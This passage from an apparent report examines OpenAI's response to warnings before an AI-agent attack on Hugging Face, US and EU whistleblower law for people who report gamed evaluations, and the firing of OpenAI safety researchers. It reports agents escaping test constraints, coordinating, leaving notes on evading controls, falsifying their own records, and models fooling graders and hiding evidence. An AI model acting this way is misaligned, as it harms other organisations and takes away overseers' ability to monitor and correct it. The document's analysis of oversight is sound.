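Deadline pressure explains the executives' answer to the two employees, since the executives gave it as their reason. It explains the decision of 27 June less easily, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that drove the attack, so no launch date depended directly on the model's score. But research schedules can also create pressure, and people who know that their executives want tests to move quickly may avoid interrupting a test even without a specific deadline. No public evidence shows whether the on-call staff knew of the executives' reply.

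### Is this only clear in hindsight?

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", without saying that anyone made a mistake. The company has a reasonable case for conceding no more than that. It calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the responders had no precedent to guide them. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster also find only the alerts that led to it. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff closed that spring without any harm following. If there were hundreds, the one on 27 June would have been hard to pick out.

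Staff could see that something was wrong without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. The test environment's two basic purposes were to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another, and by about 26 May staff had seen it fail at both. The on-call responders also established the main facts on 27 June itself, without the benefit of hindsight.

Deciding whether to pause does not require confidence that harm will follow. If p is the chance that letting a run continue leads to serious harm, L the cost of that harm and C the cost of pausing, then pausing is worthwhile when

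p × L > C

If a pause costs $200,000 in lost time and an escape would cost $50 million, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of an escape exceeds 0.4%. These figures are invented, but a few days' delay to an internal test probably would have cost far less than a break-in at another company. Agents that had already got round one set of restrictions plausibly had more than a 0.4% chance of getting round the next.

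Hindsight is therefore a fair defence for only some of these decisions. The team that saw the board in May may have taken it for an oddity of training. The decision on 27 June is harder to defend, and the restart on 7 July is the hardest, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal system, and its own responders knew that agents had been coordinating. The leaders did not know about the board, which makes their own decision more understandable, but the company was responsible for getting that information to them.

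OpenAI also says that its new monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This estimate benefits from hindsight too, because OpenAI improved its detection of these behaviours after studying the attack. An earlier page would not have been enough. The alert of 27 June reached a person two weeks before the break-in, and the run continued.

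The new rule for what happens after a page is a more useful change. OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was to let the run continue unless somebody saw a good reason to stop it. The new rule would have called for a pause, because the responders had just confirmed that the alert was real. The rule will produce many unnecessary pauses if most alerts are false, and managers with a launch approaching may be tempted to accept weak evidence that an alert is harmless.

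### California's lawsuit

In August, a group of state attorneys general argued that OpenAI had enough warning of the attack, writing to the company that "multiple red flags" had preceded it. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites a report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges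 it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court had ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported on the suit.

OpenAI's published timeline supports the view that the leaders who did not know about the message board missed the warnings rather than ignored them. The on-call staff did neither, since they investigated the alert and then made what looks like a bad decision. "Ignored" fits the executives best, if the two employees' account is right, though the executives did answer the emails.

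According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The total doesn't show in how many cases an employee or a monitor had raised the alarm first, or what happened next. The state alleges that OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about the incidents and has answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to produce the on-call notes from 27 June and the executives' emails.

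Pusateri said in a statement that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His comparison has some merit, because Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests. However, it does not address the allegation about the warning signs, which concerns what OpenAI's own people knew and did before July.

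### A release that OpenAI did stop

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

The circumstances made that easier. Pre-release tests are supposed to inform a decision that senior people have to make anyway, so nobody had to persuade an on-call responder to interrupt work in progress. The result also came two months after the attack, when another escape would have been far more embarrassing. This one decision doesn't show whether OpenAI now handles warnings better or was responding to unusual pressure, and it isn't publicly known whether an employee's objection played any part.

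Shelving a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the model behind most of it was never going to be released and did the damage during a test. For such a model, the important decision is whether to keep the test running, and whoever is on call may have to make it.

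## Which laws protect someone who reports a gamed evaluation?

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring had written to a regulator instead, their protection from dismissal would have depended on where they worked, what their jobs were and exactly what they alleged. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which seldom include AI safety problems, and that most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who wants to report a gamed evaluation therefore has to work out whether the gaming was illegal, and much gaming is not.

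### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the most specific law now in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

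The act protects only a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests whether models would help people make biological weapons clearly qualifies. A marketing writer does not, and neither does an independent contractor. Many engineers fall somewhere in between, and the act does not specify how much safety work is enough to qualify. If the engineer who found the altered server logs in the earlier example normally worked on improving the model's coding, the company could argue that critical safety incidents were never her responsibility.

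A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

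Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above this very high threshold, but the threshold applies only to reports of danger. An employee who reports a broken transparency rule does not have to show that anybody was at risk, so the transparency rules are usually the better ground for reporting a gamed evaluation.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. The act covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, outside testers such as METR, or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though the act makes that office responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public. A report to a compliance officer might also be unprotected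 if the officer has no authority over the employee and no responsibility for critical incidents. This could matter at OpenAI, where Compliance leads the review of safety concerns. Although an employee would need legal advice to know this, California's general whistleblower statute fills most of these gaps.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously on the same subjects inside the company. An employee needs only good faith to make such a report. The developer must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The law therefore gives covered staff at OpenAI a route to the board that the company's own policy leaves to the company's discretion. The exception does not cover accused managers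 of lower rank, who might still hear about the report from an officer.

SB 53's rules on proof favour the employee. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her punishment, which is the ordinary civil standard, but it need not have been the main reason. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a manager gives an engineer a poor review two months after she reported a false score, and the company then dismisses her. Under OpenAI's policy, she would have to show that the review was not honest. Under SB 53, she would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company would then have to justify it. Written criticism of her work would not help the company much if it began the week after her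 report.

A covered employee can also ask a court for an order against the developer before the case ends. In deciding, the court must consider how the retaliation might frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court may award her reasonable attorney's fees. SB 53 sets no amount of compensation and offers no reward, but remedies under other laws remain available.

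The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks the transparency rules. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. From 2027, the Attorney General must also give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on disclosures by covered employees. These reports could show whether staff use the law at all, which is not clear from the companies' own policies.

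### When a false safety result is illegal

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about their management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

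The bans cover a falsified safety evaluation if the test concerns catastrophic risk or the framework. Suppose the developer's framework required the server test in the earlier example as a measure of whether the model evades control. The developer reported 95% when the correct score was below the minimum in its own release rule, so the error was almost certainly material. If managers knew about the tampering, the company broke the law. If nobody had read the transcripts, the company could argue that it acted in good faith, but it would still have to show that publishing the score without reading them was reasonable.

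The engineer's internal report changes the company's legal position, because the company can hardly repeat the 95% figure in good faith after receiving the three calculations. It is less clear whether leaving the old system card online counts as repeating it.

The ban also covers misleading statements, so an accurate figure can still break the rule. For example, a developer would mislead readers about catastrophic risk if it tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons with safety filters on, then announced the low score as the model's underlying ability.

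SB 53 separately requires developers to report some deception by their models. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority within 24 hours.

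Ordinary reward hacking does not meet this definition. A model that copies an answer from an exposed file has not necessarily deceived anyone, and the copying is little evidence of catastrophic risk. A model that deletes a log entry to hide its actions comes closer, because the log is part of the developer's monitoring. But the developer could reply that it built the test to provoke misconduct, or that an altered log on a simulated server does not show a greater chance of 50 deaths. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the definition better, since some of them also falsified parts of their own record, but a lawyer could still dispute whether the deception itself demonstrated the increased risk.

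A developer that fails to report an incident that meets the definition violates the act, and a covered employee may report the failure. The act's employment chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which includes models below the computing threshold. An employee who manages the risks of a smaller research model can therefore qualify for protection even though her company does not have to report incidents involving that model.

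### Everyone else in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, still protects employees outside SB 53's definition. It covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a state or federal law or regulation and reports it to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or another employee with the power to investigate or correct the violation. The rules on proof are much the same as in SB 53. SB 53 also preserves the right of other employees to use section 1102.5 to report violations of its rules, so a marketing writer who learns that her company lied about a catastrophic-risk test can report the lie under that section.

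Section 1102.5 does not protect a warning about something dangerous but legal, and it does not restrict an employer's action against someone who violates trade-secret confidentiality. Transcripts and training data may well contain trade secrets, so handing over a short description of the false statement is safer than handing over the files. SB 53's protection for covered employees has no trade-secret exception.

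*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. According to a legislative analysis, the Assembly substantially amended the bill on 5 September 2025, about a week before the final vote (California Legislature, 2025). *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring notices of employees' rights but, as its title indicates, still finds it inadequate.

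The criticism is accurate about who counts as a covered employee, but how much the exclusion matters depends on what the employee reports. Most of the staff whom SB 53 leaves out can rely on section 1102.5 if they report a false statement about a safety test. They have no comparable protection if they report a danger before anything illegal has happened. For example, an engineer who trains models for ordinary coding may be the first to see one learning to evade its monitors. If the company has published nothing about that model, she may have no violation to report, and SB 53's protection for reports of danger doesn't cover her because assessing that danger isn't her job.

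Defenders of a narrow law can point to the Legislature's findings, which call for "targeted interventions" and for sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. They can also point to SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year before SB 53, after critics objected to its mandates as heavy-handed, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed SB 53, which had passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7. A narrow definition also gives the right to report dangers that break no law only to people trained to judge them, which should spare the Attorney General many mistaken reports.

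The political argument is the strongest of these. The thresholds for computing power and revenue already exempt smaller companies, so sparing them does not explain the definition of a covered employee. Extending the ban on retaliation to the rest of a large developer's staff would also put little burden on the developer unless it meant to retaliate. Mistaken reports are a more serious concern, but employees already have a reason to check their facts because they must have reasonable cause.

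### US securities law

Gamed scores can mislead investors as well as customers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. These companies include Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also help people at private companies, because the ban on securities fraud applies to private share sales. But under a 2018 Supreme Court decision, its protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. It does not protect an engineer at a private developer who complains to her manager and loses her job before she writes to the SEC. Someone who has reported to the SEC can recover double back pay. She may also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if her original information leads to sanctions above $1 million.

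A false score is securities fraud only if the company deceived investors about something that mattered to them. A two-point gain from choosing the variant that happened to score highest probably would not matter, but a false claim that a model had passed a test required for its release might matter if the company was raising money based on that release. The SEC has brought cases over "AI washing", in which a business overstates its use of AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions two settled cases against investment advisers. Those firms had misdescribed their own use of AI, so the cases only loosely support treating a gamed benchmark as fraud.

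The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is broader in one respect, because it forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to privately held companies, including Monolith Resources, an energy company it fined $225,000 in 2023 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so an AI developer could comply with it and still forbid staff to speak to journalists.

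### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower chapter like California's. Employees in New York rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers both suspected violations of law and activities that an employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and individual independent contractors. Before going to a public body, an employee must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as when she reasonably fears that the employer will destroy evidence. The RAISE Act helps her indirectly, because it requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and breaches of those duties are further violations she can report.

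Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of illegality, with New York as the exception. But Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has similar wording to New York's. Since January 2025, it has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. This protection predates Illinois's frontier AI law and doesn't depend on it.

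An engineer in New York or Illinois who sees a model learning to evade its monitors has a better argument for legal protection than a colleague in California whom SB 53 does not cover. But she still has to describe a particular danger to the public, which is hard if her only evidence is a set of odd transcripts.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Before then, the Directive protected a person reporting a breach of the AI Act only if the conduct also broke another EU law the Directive covered, such as one on product safety.

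The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders and people who work for a company's suppliers. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. They may report inside the company or directly to an authority. If a reporter shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

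The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Normally a person must first report to an authority and receive no appropriate response in time, usually within three months. She may speak publicly at once if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, or to believe that an authority would not deal with the breach effectively. OpenAI's policy describes these circumstances only in its EU appendix. SB 53 has no equivalent.

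The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce such risks. The European Commission can fine a provider that gives it misleading information in reply to a formal request. Someone who reports that a provider answered such a request with a falsified result would therefore be reporting an infringement. A gamed score that appears only in an advertisement probably does not infringe the AI Act, though it may break EU consumer law, which the Directive also covers.

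Since November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has run an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a model provider can report suspected breaches. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous while answering follow-up questions. The tool gives them access to staff who specialise in these models, which California's Attorney General may not be able to offer.

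EU member states enforce the protection from retaliation through their own laws, so an engineer in Dublin or Paris can bring a claim in a local court. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office the same transcript, but she would struggle to use Irish or French law against an American employer who dismissed her in California. Most staff at the largest developers work in the United States, which limits the value of the EU's broader protection.

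### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give AI workers their own whistleblower protections. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with supporters from both parties. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cites as a reason the restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage AI workers from approaching the government.

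The bill would cover reports of "AI violations" and of security vulnerabilities that could let someone steal AI technology. According to Legal 500, AI violations include breaches of federal law in developing or using AI and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Sayidali and colleagues give the standard as a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They consider this the bill's most important feature, because many serious AI risks are not illegal. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe. Koch, one of Sayidali's two co-authors, campaigns for such protections through AIWI, but the text of the two measures clearly shows that the bill's standard differs from SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

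Under the bill described in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues write that the bill would bar companies from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into arbitration. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

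Legal 500 says the bill would protect independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues describe protection for contractors as an addition in a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It is therefore safer to cite the amendment for the claim that contractors would qualify.

The Senate referred the original bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Chuck Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter recorded no further action by June 2026. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

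In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids a recorded vote, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News explains in a report on another bill, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

The defence bill offered a better chance because Congress passes one every year. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text, with little time and major disagreements over spending. Any bill not passed before Congress's term ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

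Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley and his fellow Republicans will lose the power to set the agenda, but the proposal could still pass because Coons and other Democrats have supported it.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would, for three years, override state laws specifically regulating AI model development. The draft includes some whistleblower protections, but if it overrode SB 53's transparency rules, the breaches that are easiest for Californian employees to report could stop counting as violations, even if the employment chapter survived. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write that draft,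 is now reworking a different bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report cited in the roundup, her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

### Four reports

Four invented cases show how much depends on the subject of a report and the job of the person who makes it.

- **Inflated marketing benchmark.** A company advertises a coding score of 80%, although its staff know that the model copied its answers in a tenth of the passing runs.
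- **False safety result.** A developer publishes that its model passed a dangerous-capability test required by its framework. Managers know that the model cheated and that an honest count would have meant failure.
- **Unreleased model.** An engineer finds that a research model has learned to fool its grader and hide the evidence. The company has made no public statement about the model, and her manager continues the training.
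- **Contractor.** A freelance worker preparing training data finds the answers to a safety benchmark in the files. She does not know whether the developer will publish the model's score.

In the first three cases, the reporter is an employee whose job includes assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. All four people work in California, except in the EU column, where they work in the EU. Each reports to a recipient that the law accepts. The last column shows what the federal bill would do if Congress passed it.

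| Report | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | US securities law | EU law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated marketing benchmark | No | Probably, as false advertising | Doubtful | Doubtful, perhaps through consumer law | Doubtful |
| False safety result | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Unreleased model | Doubtful | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Contractor | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

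An employee who reports the false safety result has the best protection because the result involves a specific illegal statement. The marketing benchmark falls outside SB 53, since coding ability is not a catastrophic risk, but California's laws against false advertising may make the claim illegal. The employee would have a weaker case if the company had published the best of twenty variants on a leaderboard whose rules allowed it. If the company had used the false score to win a federal contract, she might also have a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered.

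The case of the unreleased model is closest to the events before the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI employee who raised the alarm on 27 June might have been able to show that the company was breaching its own framework. If not, SB 53 would have protected her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that agents scanning an internal network posed a catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill's lower standard, she could have pointed to a danger to other companies' systems without having to foresee $1 billion in damage. In the EU, she might have had no infringement to report, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

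In California, both the contractor's status and what she has found make her protection uncertain. Both California laws protect employees, though she might qualify under section 1102.5 if a court decided that the company had misclassified her. She would qualify as a reporter under the EU Directive and New York's section 740. But having test answers in training data is not in itself illegal, and they may have got there by accident. They become evidence of a violation if the developer publishes the resulting score as a fair measure of safety, and she may never learn whether it did.

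A contractor has some protection if she reports a suspected crime or other violation of law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives any individual, including a contractor, immunity from trade-secret claims for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about it. The Act does not require the developer to renew her contract.

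## What has happened to AI employees who raised concerns?

Several AI employees who raised concerns have lost their jobs, and others have resigned to speak freely. Their concerns were mostly about security, the pace of development or whether people could still monitor what models were doing, and few of them had complained about test results themselves. Their cases still suggest what someone who reports a gamed evaluation might face, because they would work for the same companies under the same secrecy rules.

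### Equity, leaks and an open letter in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Those who refused, or who later criticised the company, could lose all the equity they had already earned (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, wrote that he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave around the time of artificial general intelligence, and said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A few days after the practice became public, OpenAI promised not to enforce the clause.

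Kokotajlo's complaint was about the company's general conduct, but a clause like this covers every subject, so it would also have deterred a former employee from saying that a published score was false. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that they had filed a complaint over the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

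The same article reports that OpenAI sped through GPT-4 Omni's safety tests to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns about the schedule. The company replied that it had not cut corners. Rushing a test is different from gaming it, but it leaves less time to read the transcripts. *Letter from Sen Warren and Rep Trahan to Sam Altman* describes a related case, in which Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The admission came only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

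In April 2024, OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo about OpenAI's weak protections against theft of its secrets, and that the company had cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

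In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints it. The letter asked the companies for four commitments:

- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
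- to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise such concerns openly with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI responded that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both are internal, so they meet at most part of the second request. The fourth request is the most radical because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. OpenAI's current policy gives staff less freedom to contact independent safety organisations than to contact regulators, and contact with safety organisations led to the best-documented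 dispute so far.

### The three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by *Hindustan Times*, gives the fullest account of the months before. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Wang and leaders from OpenAI and its main rivals were co-authors.

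In the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

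Korbak dealt with Greenblatt because Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

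On 1 September, The Information published an article about a new technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

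Each of them gives a different explanation. The table below draws on the *Journal*'s article and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries NPR's reporting.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the sole reason |
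| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | As for Korbak |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement on 9 October, it said a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report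 that at least some of the information related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni wrote that the three researchers lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Two weeks later he sounded less sure, writing that part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

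Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The three researchers have released a letter they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and described what they were told in their final meetings. Korbak says he received nothing in writing. In the letter, they deny being the source for The Information and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to reporters. OpenAI has not published its findings or said what each person shared and with whom. The deleted messages might have shown whether the researchers leaked information.

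OpenAI had a legitimate interest to protect. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", it still excluded model architectures because it considered them too likely to leak. Disappearing messages look bad to an investigator, even if Korbak is right that people throughout Silicon Valley regard them as basic security practice. But OpenAI's account of Wang's dismissal is clearly incomplete. She says the company cited her access to the email as the reason, while OpenAI says it had no problem with the access and has not publicly named anything else she did.

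Both accounts could also be partly true. A manager tired of two researchers' arguments about monitoring might have punished a real but minor breach more harshly than usual. Only OpenAI's internal messages could show whether this happened.

The researchers raised concerns about monitoring and outside access, and had not accused anyone of falsifying a score. Their case is still closely relevant to evaluation gaming because developers catch much of that gaming by reading the chain of thought.

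### What has happened since

An unnamed research leader told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to admit outside evaluators. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI had not done so by late October, when it said it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood.

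Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), though the letter cannot compel him to answer. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Press coverage up to the end of October mentions no lawsuit or other legal claim by the three.

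Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, and Korbak has a grievance, but their fear would be natural even if OpenAI's account were entirely accurate, because employees who want to follow the rules cannot tell from the company's statements which rules the three broke. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really going on, which would make the audits less useful.

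### A lawsuit against xAI, and an earlier dismissal at OpenAI

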